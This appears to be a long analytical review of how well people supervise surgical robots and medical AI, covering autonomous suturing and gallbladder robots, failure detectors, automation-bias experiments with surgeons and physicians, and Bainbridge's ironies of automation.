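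How often an accepted registration is wrong matters more for the patient. The paper's figures imply that the AI accepted about 41 per cent of the test set and that about 45 per cent of those acceptances were mistakes. Hospitals would presumably see a far smaller share of bad registrations than the test set contained, so the 45 per cent figure is not a forecast. The participants did well when the AI was right but often failed to overrule it when it was wrong, and explanations helped only modestly.

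A revised version of the paper, *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), still found that the AI alone was most accurate. It also reports that people working with the AI had better sensitivity and specificity than "standalone approaches". Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so if these people had beaten the AI on both over the same cases, they would also have been more accurate. Both findings can be true if the measures came from different mixes of cases, or if the comparison was mainly with people working alone.

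It is unclear how well these findings apply to surgeons. The AI experiment used engineers, because technical staff might do such checks in future, and the volunteers in the mock operating room averaged about 24 years old. An orthopaedic surgeon knows the anatomy better and can look at the open wound. But a surgeon also has a patient to look after, while these participants had nothing else to do. The 2 mm limit is also somewhat arbitrary, since the tolerance for placing screws in the spine ranges from zero to 3.8 mm depending on the location.

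None of the experiments followed people as they came to rely on a machine, so they don't show a decline. They suggest that people may be poor at this check from the start, in which case a human in the loop adds less protection than it appears to.

### Displays, previews and force feedback

Several research groups have proposed ways to make the check easier, such as displaying how uncertain the registration is. Cho's review describes work by Geshvadi and colleagues that shows how confidence in a registration varies across the surgical field during a virtual brain tumour operation. Showing this variation is sensible because a rotation error can be negligible near one landmark and serious further away. But software can report high confidence in a wrong result. In the experiment with five engineers, the explanations indicated whether the model was certain and included a heat map of the image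 regions that influenced it, but accuracy was no better than with the verdict alone. Five people are too few to reject the idea, but the result does not support it.

A second proposal is to preview the robot's movements in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot and the patient. A preview could expose a bad plan or an unexpected movement. It would not expose a registration error if the software used the same faulty registration to position the virtual patient, because the cut would look correct in the preview. Augmented reality, which overlays the plan on the surgeon's view of the real patient, seems more promising for catching registration errors because the surgeon can compare the two directly, although the overlay must also be aligned accurately. Vörös and colleagues built such a system for placing screws in the spine, and it also lets the surgeon adjust the plan during the operation.

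A useful check needs information that the registration did not use. For example, the surgeon could touch a tracked pointer to a bony landmark left out of the registration and see whether the monitor shows the pointer in the same place. This is much easier to judge by eye than a whole image.

Force feedback lets the surgeon feel the resistance that the tool meets. Chen and colleagues combined it with augmented reality and a model of the surgeon's visual attention for drilling into vertebrae, and Cho reports that the combination outperformed both full human control and full robot control. This is the most encouraging result of the group, but it comes from shared control, in which the surgeon helps to guide the drill throughout, so it doesn't show whether force feedback would help a surgeon who only watches. Force feedback also warns the surgeon only after the tool has touched the tissue, and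 if a misplaced cavity still lies within bone, the resistance may hardly change.

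## Autonomous soft-tissue surgery in the laboratory

A milling robot can follow a plan that the surgeon approved before the first cut, because bone keeps its shape, but soft tissue stretches, swells and moves as the patient breathes. A robot that sews soft tissue has to make and revise its plan as the tissue shifts, so the surgeon has more to approve or watch during the operation. Most of the evidence on these robots comes from plastic models, dead tissue and a few live animals.

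### Sewing intestine with STAR

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two cut ends of intestine together, an operation called an anastomosis. An early version did this in open surgery on pigs in 2016. The team held the intestine still outside the pig's body, the robot planned a single line of stitches, and the operator monitored every sub-step. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) report in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* that the 2016 version completed only 57.8 per cent of its stitches without an adjustment.

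Their newer version works through small openings in the abdomen while the intestine moves with the animal's breathing. The operator starts the planning, and the software waits for a pause in the breathing, measures the tissue, draws up two stitching plans and discards any in which the tool would hit the tissue. The operator then chooses between evenly spaced stitches and extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent.

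The robot places a stitch and waits while an assistant clears the loose thread. It then pulls the stitch tight and measures the tissue again. If the tissue has moved by more than 3 mm, the robot alerts the operator, who starts and approves a new plan. Otherwise it carries on. When a stitch misses, the operator interrupts the robot, shifts the tool's position slightly on the screen and has the robot repeat the stitch. The operator is therefore in the loop for each plan and on the loop for the sewing, as with a milling robot, but may have to switch between these roles several times in one operation.

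In tests on five plastic models of the bowel, STAR placed 118 stitches and the operator made 20 corrections, about one for every six stitches. Twelve of the corrections were at corners. Four surgeons sewed the same kind of model with a teleoperated da Vinci and with hand-held instruments. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did, but it took 55 minutes on average, against 32 with the da Vinci and 51 by hand. Replanning and supervision, which the da Vinci surgeons did not need, took almost 20 of the 55 minutes.

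The operator watched on a flat image, which Saeidi and colleagues considered sufficient because the robot measured depth itself. The da Vinci surgeons had a three-dimensional view. A flat image may be enough to see that a stitch has missed, but it would handicap a supervisor who had to take over the sewing. Nobody had to do so in these tests, because the robot sewed even the corrected stitches.

### More human control in live pigs

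In the operations on four live pigs, the operator also had to fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve each firing of the needle. This moved the operator from on the loop to in the loop for the riskiest movement.

The operator corrected 29 of the 86 stitches, twice the rate in the plastic models. The rate ranged from 4 corrections in 24 stitches for one pig to 11 in 24 for another. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra corrections to differences in the animals' size, swollen tissue, leaks of the gas that holds the abdomen open, and bending of the tool. They count the other 66 per cent of stitches as correct at the first attempt, although a person had still approved the needle.

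The count of corrections also depends on both how many errors the robot made and how many the operator noticed, so a careless operator would have made STAR look more autonomous. The 29 corrections mean 29 badly placed stitches if the operator noticed every one, but about 36 if the operator noticed only 80 per cent of them.

One surgeon operated on a fifth pig by hand for comparison, taking 26 minutes compared with STAR's average of 62, and repositioned the needle nine times over 21 stitches. A week later, the team tested how much pressure each join could withstand, up to a limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached the limit, but STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins, which seems to overstate these results.

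### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

Axel Krieger, the senior researcher on the 2022 STAR paper, also worked on a robot that needs no approvals. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2025) describes using a da Vinci robot to clip and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders. The initials stand for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, and the hierarchy consists of two policies, which are learned rules that turn what a robot senses into what it does next.

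The high-level policy chooses the next step and expresses it in words. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), it produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag. The low-level policy, which moves the instruments, receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction if it is off.

Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can give them too. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that the robot responds to and learns from spoken commands and corrections. A surgeon could redirect one arm by a few millimetres without touching the controls, which gives a supervisor an option between watching and taking over. The surgeon would still have to notice the problem and describe it in time.

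The researchers trained both policies on about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example with a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. Recovery matters because small risks accumulate over a long procedure. If each of n tasks succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of completing the procedure = pⁿ.

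The clipping and cutting consisted of 17 tasks. A robot that succeeded at 99 per cent of tasks and could not recover from a mistake would finish about 84 per cent of procedures. At 95 per cent per task, it would finish about 42 per cent.

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks without human intervention on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen in training. It corrected itself six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that it took longer than a human surgeon but achieved results comparable to an expert's.

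The researchers worked ex vivo, on organs taken from dead pigs. In one demonstration they used red dye to imitate blood, which tests whether the robot can cope with the colour but not with a bleed that gets worse until someone stops it. The robot did only the clipping and cutting, not the exposure beforehand or the separation of the gallbladder from the liver. Kim and colleagues call this "step-level autonomy", which is more accurate than the press reports of a full operation. Eight successes are also few, since a robot that failed in 30 per cent of procedures would still succeed eight times in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

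The human's part in the two projects was as follows.

| Test | Planning during the operation | Human approval | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, open surgery on pigs (2016) | Robot drew up one plan | Operator monitored each sub-step | 42% of stitches |
| STAR, plastic bowel (2022) | Robot proposed two plans | Operator chose a plan and approved any new one | 20 over 118 stitches |
| STAR, live pigs (2022) | Robot proposed plans, with fewer options | Operator approved the plan and the firing of the needle | 29 over 86 stitches |
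| SRT-H, pig gallbladders ex vivo (2025) | Robot chose each step | None | None in eight procedures |

The robot's self-corrections could make supervision harder. In one of the project's videos, the clip applier moves toward both tubes before the high-level policy redirects it to one. A surgeon watching this in a patient would see the start of a serious error without knowing whether the robot was about to fix it. Stopping the robot each time would cause several needless interruptions per operation. A surgeon who learned to wait might wait too long if the robot did not recover. The gallbladder trials did not test this, because no human had to intervene.

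### Live animals in 2026

Autonomous robots have since performed short surgical tasks in live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a learned policy that removed the appendix from rabbits through small openings. Its training data came from a surgeon operating with sensor-equipped instruments. The researchers ran the policy on four live rabbits in one day, and it completed the operation in three of them.

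The policy was in control for 34, 17 and 15 seconds in those three animals. In the first rabbit, it moved a grasper in, lifted the tissue, closed a second instrument on it and cut it with an electrically heated tool. The researchers believe that no learned policy had activated such a tool in a living body before. In the fourth rabbit, one arm was in an awkward position when the policy was due to take over, and an automatic limit stopped the arm before the policy could move it.

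Software, rather than a watching surgeon, triggered the safety stop in the fourth rabbit. A human might have struggled to stop the tool during the cut, because the policy fired it for only three to five seconds in each animal.

A robot that operates on an animal may also be teleoperated. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that Smits and colleagues used to implant heart valves. A person controlled the robot in the animal. Smits and colleagues tested the AI-guided positioning only in a phantom, an artificial model of the anatomy.

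Other robots automate a supporting job for a whole operation. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes software that provided the camera view throughout soft-tissue operations in living subjects. Surgeons reported less workload than with a human assistant. They still did all the cutting and sewing, so this kind of automation leaves their active performance largely intact.

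Yang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that AI-assisted robots still mainly aid clinicians and have not fundamentally changed clinical practice.

### Who notices the problem

STAR's operator had to notice each missed stitch. A robot could instead detect that it is likely to fail and ask for help. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on the human to catch failures is a heavy burden, because the person has to monitor the robot continuously and predict what it will do next. Penza and colleagues also want robots to recognize when they have too little information to act reliably.

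Thompson and colleagues built such a detector for a robot that pulls soft tissue into a desired shape. The robot's controller had learned the task in simulation on a soft box. On real chicken muscle, it succeeded in all 20 trials that resembled its training, but in only one of the 15 that differed from it, for example because the grasp was badly chosen or the shape was unfamiliar.

The detector uses five versions of the controller, which the researchers trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each version proposes a movement, and the robot follows their average. One might expect strong disagreement among the five to predict failure, but the amount of disagreement said little. Its change over the first step was much more informative:

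change in disagreement = disagreement after the first step − disagreement at the start.

The disagreement usually fell further in successful trials than in failed ones. The researchers computed this change separately for the gripper's position and rotation. If the disagreement does not fall far enough, the robot stops and requests help, and a human finishes the task by teleoperation. The researchers tested the detector in 40 trials on chicken and beef, 21 of which the robot would have failed on its own.

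| Signal that triggers a request | Requests when the robot would have failed | Requests when it would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 of 21 | 4 of 19 |
| Rotation | 19 of 21 | 8 of 19 |
| Either | 20 of 21 | 9 of 19 |

With the position signal, the combined failure rate of human and robot fell from 52.5 to 5 per cent. This large improvement depends on the person as well as the detector, because the robot requested help in 23 of the 40 trials and the failure rate could be 5 per cent only if the human succeeded in all 23. Thompson and colleagues write that the position signal still allowed autonomous work in about 79 per cent of trials, but that figure covers only the 19 trials in which the robot needed no help. Over all 40, the robot worked alone in 17 (42.5 per cent) and failed in two of those.

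False alarms have a cost too, because they take the surgeon away from something else, perhaps another patient or another robot. Thompson and colleagues include this in the quantity that they want to minimize, which is proportional to

missed failures + q × false alarms,

where q is the chance that a false alarm leads to a failure elsewhere. Their results show how much depends on q. Using either signal instead of position alone prevents one missed failure but adds five false alarms, so it is worth doing only if q is below one in five. Nobody has measured q for surgeons, and it would presumably be much higher for someone supervising three robots than for someone supervising one.

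The right setting can also change with the task. In ten more trials, a human teleoperated one arm while the controller moved the other. The position signal triggered seven requests, only one of them necessary. The rotation signal, previously the worse of the two, triggered one request, which was correct.

### Warnings inside blood vessels

Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, tested a failure detector that runs throughout the task. Their robot steers a guidewire and catheter from a vein in the neck to a large vein at the top of the brain, the route for implanting an electrode device without opening the skull. At every control step, a second program, the detector, estimates the chance that the attempt will fail within the next 20 steps, and a warning appears if the estimate is 50 per cent or more.

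In 1,000 simulated attempts, the robot failed 206 times, and the program warned of 205 of those failures. The share of failures it caught ranged from 99.3 to 100 per cent, depending on the route and the anatomy. It also gave a warning in 16 of the 794 successful attempts, or 2 per cent.

The physical tests used plastic models of two people's veins, with X-ray images to guide the robot. The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 runs. The estimated risk rose before failures, but it was also high in successful runs. On the first half of the route, the average estimate for successful runs stayed above the warning threshold for much of the later part of the run. A surgeon would therefore often have been warned when the robot was about to succeed.

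Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the motion, timing or image coordinates differed too much between the simulator and the physical model. Timing may matter because the program's inputs included how far the attempt had progressed. Successful simulated attempts took 10 to 13 seconds on average, and those that had not reached the target after about 60 seconds counted as failures, so the program may have partly learned to associate long attempts with failure. Because the real robot was slower, successful physical runs took 85 to 188 seconds on average, and a program that had learned this association could have treated them as failures.

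"Failure" here also means not reaching the target. The researchers did not measure the force on the vessel wall or any damage to it, so a surgeon could not take the lack of a warning to mean that the vessel was safe.

The simulated warnings typically came 2.9 to 3.6 seconds before the failure. A stuck wire is not urgent, but three seconds would be very short notice for a surgeon who was looking elsewhere and had to prevent an injury. Thompson and colleagues' detector has the advantage of working at the first movement, before the robot has done much to the tissue, but it would miss a problem that developed later.

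Robertshaw and colleagues also had the robot respond without waiting for the human, pulling the guidewire back if the estimate stayed above 80 per cent for six steps in a row. They did not run matching tests without the retraction, so nobody knows whether it helped. Pulling back could prolong the procedure or interrupt a robot that would have recovered.

Yang and colleagues recommend automating the hardest parts of a procedure first, and they identify steering through the vessels as the hardest part of removing clots from the brain. If a robot performing this step requested help, the clinician would have to take over the most difficult part of the procedure in a patient whose vessels the robot had already failed to navigate.

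### The supervisor as an unmeasured part of the system

The STAR team counted the operator's corrections and timed the supervision, while the SRT-H experiments had no corrections to count. A human repeatedly rescued the task in Thompson and colleagues' trials, but the team recorded each rescue only as a success or a failure, without scoring its speed or quality. None of these teams reported how many faults the supervisor missed or how often the supervisor stopped a robot that was performing well, so takeover performance remains unknown.

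Research on less autonomous robots has a similar gap. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of robots that assist a surgeon, mostly by moving the camera. It excluded 41 of the 96 articles assessed in full because they did not report on human factors. The 32 studies it included generally found benefits such as lower workload and shorter task times, but they tested surgeons who were operating with a robotic assistant. Lower workload helps a surgeon who is operating, but in one who only watches, it could just as well mean that attention has drifted.

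Robertshaw and colleagues propose comparing an operator alone, an operator with warnings, and an automatic response. That experiment would show whether warnings help people or merely interrupt them. It should also include failures that trigger no warning, because Thompson and colleagues' position signal missed two of 21 failures, and a surgeon who expects the robot to request help may stop looking for problems.

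## Surgeons asked to approve wrong AI suggestions

Morais, Godbole and colleagues measured how often surgeons reject an AI's wrong suggestions about where to cut, using still images instead of a working robot. The surgeons accepted about three in five of the wrong suggestions, according to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), the surgical newsletter STITCHES's summary of the group's paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*.

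### Suggested incisions on still images

In the experiment, 19 surgeons accepted or rejected incisions suggested by overlays on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The overlays looked like the output of an AI system but did not come from one.

The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6 per cent) and 76.9 per cent of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4 per cent of their responses were right. These figures imply 231 responses, about 12 per surgeon, of which 160 were to correct suggestions. STITCHES gives no separate results for the two phases it mentions and does not compare junior and senior surgeons.

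By the same arithmetic, someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons. The surgeons stopped 28 wrong incisions but also made 37 needless rejections. The comparison is a little unfair to them because it counts both kinds of mistake equally, even though a wrong incision can injure a bile duct and a needless rejection may only waste some time.

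Almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate. Suppose instead that 10 of every 100 are wrong, and that surgeons accept wrong suggestions and correct ones each at the same rate as in the experiment.

| Suggestions | Surgeon accepts | Surgeon rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong | About 6 | About 4 |
| 90 correct | About 69 | About 21 |

With the surgeon's review, about 8 per cent of the suggestions the robot carries out would be wrong, down from 10 per cent. The surgeon would also reject about five correct suggestions for each wrong one caught, which could still be worthwhile near a bile duct. But if only one suggestion in 100 were wrong, the surgeon would reject about 58 correct ones for each error caught. A surgeon who kept interrupting the robot when it was right might well stop interrupting it.

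### How well the surgeons could tell the difference

A surgeon might accept a wrong suggestion because they cannot see that it is wrong, or because they are inclined to accept whatever the machine suggests. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that each suggestion gives the surgeon an impression of how good it is. Correct suggestions look better on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong suggestions look better than some correct ones. The surgeon accepts any suggestion that looks better than a personal threshold.

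Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression of a correct suggestion and that of a wrong one, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of correct suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. For the surgeons in the experiment,

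d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) ≈ 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47.

A d′ of zero would mean that the surgeons could not tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. At a d′ of 0.47, a surgeon shown a correct and a wrong suggestion side by side would pick the correct one about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At a d′ of 2, the figure would be 92 per cent.

The surgeons also had a low threshold for accepting suggestions, since they accepted most of the correct ones and most of the wrong ones. With a d′ of 0.47, surgeons who raised their threshold enough to reject 90 per cent of the wrong suggestions would also reject about 79 per cent of the correct ones. Telling surgeons to be more careful would therefore help little unless it made them examine the anatomy more closely, which could raise d′.

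The estimate is rough because it rests on only 71 wrong suggestions. A 95 per cent confidence interval for d′ runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, and it should be wider because each surgeon gave several responses. Combining everyone's responses can also hide large differences between surgeons, for example if a few judged well and others accepted nearly everything.

### Approving without checking

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes how automation bias can lead people to follow a recommendation despite evidence against it, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert. A surgeon makes the first error by approving a wrong incision that the system suggested, and the second by overlooking a bleed because no warning appeared.

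Complacency is a related problem, in which a person who trusts a system checks it less often or less carefully. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. *The digital scalpel*, an article on surgical innovation, similarly describes them as two forms of the same problem, in which people who trust a system enough become less able to detect its errors and respond to them.

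Surgeons in the loop can show complacency as well as automation bias, even though complacency is easier to associate with surgeons on the loop. For example, a surgeon may approve a proposal by pressing the pedal after only a glance. The need for approval guarantees that the robot waits, but not that the surgeon examines the anatomy before approving.

A surgeon's approval adds protection only to the extent that the surgeon would respond differently to a wrong suggestion than to a correct one. An overlay showing where to cut can weaken that difference, because the surgeon can judge whether the line looks reasonable, which is easier than working out where to cut. A line a few millimetres from the right place will often look reasonable. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to put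 effort into seeking other information.

People also defer more when a suggestion is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In gallbladder surgery, surgeons most need help identifying the cystic duct when fat and inflammation hide it, which is also when they are least able to check the AI's answer.

Surgeons may be as easily misled by a persuasive argument as by a line on an image. Leon and colleagues wrote 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios and had surgeons rate the answers of five language models. The surgeons then saw expert reference answers and could revise their ratings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports that 7.57 per cent of ratings changed from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59 per cent changed the other way. Leon and colleagues concluded that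 the main problem was that surgeons accepted plausible but incorrect reasoning. However, most ratings did not change after the surgeons saw the reference answers.

Doctors can also trust a machine too little. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and reports that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Aversion could explain some of the correct incisions that the surgeons rejected. The same group, or even the same person, can show both automation bias and aversion if they have only a vague idea of when the machine is right.

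### Why the experiment does not show a decline

If a surgeon would have cut in the same wrong place without the overlay, automation bias didn't cause the mistake. Identifying the mistakes that the overlay did cause requires a score for the same surgeons judging the same images unaided, which STITCHES doesn't give. The 60.6 per cent therefore shows that surgeons often failed to stop errors, but not that the overlays made their judgement worse.

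Even with an unaided score, the experiment would show only the immediate effect of a suggestion. To find a decline, a researcher would have to repeat the test after the surgeons had used the AI for months and see whether they accepted more wrong suggestions.

It is also not always clear whether an incision is wrong, because two competent surgeons may prefer to open the tissue in slightly different places. The surgeons in the experiment rejected 23 per cent of the suggestions that counted as correct, so they may have disagreed with the researchers' answers in some frames. If they did, some of the 43 "wrong" acceptances could also be differences of opinion. Suggestions that would injure the bile duct would make a better test, because there is much less room for disagreement about whether they are wrong.

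The still frames probably made the task harder than it would be during surgery, when a surgeon can pull on the tissue, move the camera and watch how the layers separate. But a surgeon who is operating also has other things to attend to. The participants may have been less careful because there was no patient, although in the mock operating room at Johns Hopkins, greater realism increased people's effort much more than their accuracy.

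Doctors also accept wrong suggestions when real patients are at risk. *Black Box Warning* cites research on computer readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting. The tasks are too different to read much into the gap between a quarter and three in five.

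A trial of live overlays could deal with some of these objections. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a copy of a trial registration, describes a plan to enrol 70 participants. One AI model colours safe areas green and unsafe areas red on the live image, and another gives written feedback on three criteria. Researchers could not ethically plant wrong overlays in these operations, so they would have to wait for the models to make mistakes and record how surgeons responded.

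### Experiments that compare aided and unaided judgement

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) describes an online experiment outside surgery, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led experts to overturn a judgement they had got right alone.

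That 7 per cent is closer to a true measure of automation bias than the 60.6 per cent, because it leaves out errors that the experts would have made anyway. We therefore can't use the two figures to compare bias in surgeons and pathologists. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by developing measures of AI influence that go beyond how often users agree with the machine, and applies them to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions.

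Time pressure did not make the pathology experts' reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make their consequences worse. The more experienced experts relied less on the AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect of experience among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

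| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares results with good and bad advice, so the difference in each row includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. But the three groups did about equally well with good advice. Experience made a large difference only when the advice was bad, and even the most experienced radiologists were then wrong more often than right.

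This matters for surgeons whose operating experience comes to depend on automation. With good suggestions, a surgeon who had rarely operated unaided might look as capable as a veteran, and the difference would appear only when the machine made a mistake. None of these experiments followed clinicians long enough to show such a change. Colonoscopy provides better evidence on the separate question of whether clinicians lose unaided skill by working with AI.

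### Doctors who received faulty ChatGPT advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025, of 44 physicians who were free to ignore bad advice from an AI. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how they fail, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

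Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference materials and an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

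| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores ran from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The averages also understate the gap in the faulty cases, because half of the second group's cases contained no error. If those physicians matched the first group on their three sound cases, they gave the correct top diagnosis in only about 62 per cent of the faulty ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

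The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that bad advice was worse than none. Doctors with faulty advice did worse than doctors with good advice, but they would have done somewhat worse even if they had spotted every error, because they would still have lost the help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline, and accuracy fell significantly below that baseline with incorrect AI advice.

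The physicians diagnosed written cases, had more than 12 minutes per case on average, and could look things up. A surgeon may have only seconds to approve an incision, but can inspect the patient's anatomy directly, which is better evidence than a written description.

### Possible remedies

In the trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to faulty AI advice. The training may still have helped, because every participant had it and untrained doctors might have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another randomized trial, with 60 participants, that also enrolled only physicians with AI training. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give both groups the same faulty advice. Surgeons might benefit more from practice at spotting wrong proposals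 on video than from a general course, since their difficulty seems to lie in judging particular images.

**Confidence displays.** The evidence is better for warnings about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomized 72 physicians with AI training to receive ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two extra cues. One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors.

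Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anything from trivial to about as large as the harm in the earlier trial. Everyone in the treatment group received both cues, so the trial can't show which one worked.

The traffic light also reflected input from other models, not only ChatGPT's own confidence. A surgical version would need similarly independent information. Three vision models trained on the same operating videos might all mislabel the same unusual duct, and the surgeon would then see a green light for a wrong incision.

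Explaining why the AI made a suggestion has had mixed results. Pesapane and colleagues gave radiologists AI advice with heat maps of the image areas that influenced it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, this cut the rate of automation bias roughly in half, to 17.8 per cent (32 of 180). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Explanations also did not help the five engineers who checked registrations at Johns Hopkins. The results may differ partly because the kinds of error differed. A heat map can show that the software relied on the wrong part of the image, but the map will look fine if the software relied on the right tube and gave it the wrong name.

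A surgeon could also commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians did so too, particularly when a language model's explanation came first. This supports having surgeons judge first, although reading a recommendation differs from looking at an overlay on a surgical image.

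In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon could mark the cystic duct on the screen before the software revealed its own label. The robot would proceed if the two labels matched; otherwise, the surgeon would have to look again, perhaps with a colleague. Doing this for every stroke of a dissection would be tedious, but a team could reserve it for the few irreversible steps, such as cutting the duct. The check would miss errors that the surgeon and the software both made, but it would record the surgeon's unaided judgement in every operation, so a hospital could see whether that judgement was getting worse.

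## Taking back control after supervising

A surgeon on the loop has to notice a fault while the instruments are moving, stop them, and perhaps finish the task by hand. Researchers have long suspected that people who were only watching a task handle faults less well than people who were already doing it. Most of the evidence comes from control rooms, cockpits and cars.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

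Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but leave operators the jobs that nobody could work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that monitoring would leave operators badly prepared to take over manual control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The operator then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. A surgeon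 who takes over a dissection from a robot could face the same problem if the tissue starts to bleed, because the robot may have damaged it or the surgeon may have pulled too hard.

A second problem affects even operators whose skills are intact. People who control a process keep a running mental picture of it that includes predictions and decisions as well as readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly must act on very little information. A veteran surgeon could therefore take over badly on the first day with a new robot, before any loss of skill.

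The operator also has to notice the fault. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot stay visually attentive for more than about half an hour to something that rarely changes. She concluded that people cannot do the job of watching for rare faults, so alarms have to do it. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

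The half-hour limit may be too pessimistic for soft-tissue surgery. Tissue moves and instruments cut, so the camera image changes much more than a steady dial, even if faults are rare. Watching a robot mill bone is probably closer to the vigilance experiments. Bainbridge's other warning, that operators stop monitoring properly when a machine has worked acceptably for a long time, applies to both kinds of surgery.

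### Watching compared with deciding

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to give advice or make decisions. The system then failed, and they had to continue without it. Those with poor situation awareness took longer to decide, and how much control participants had over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

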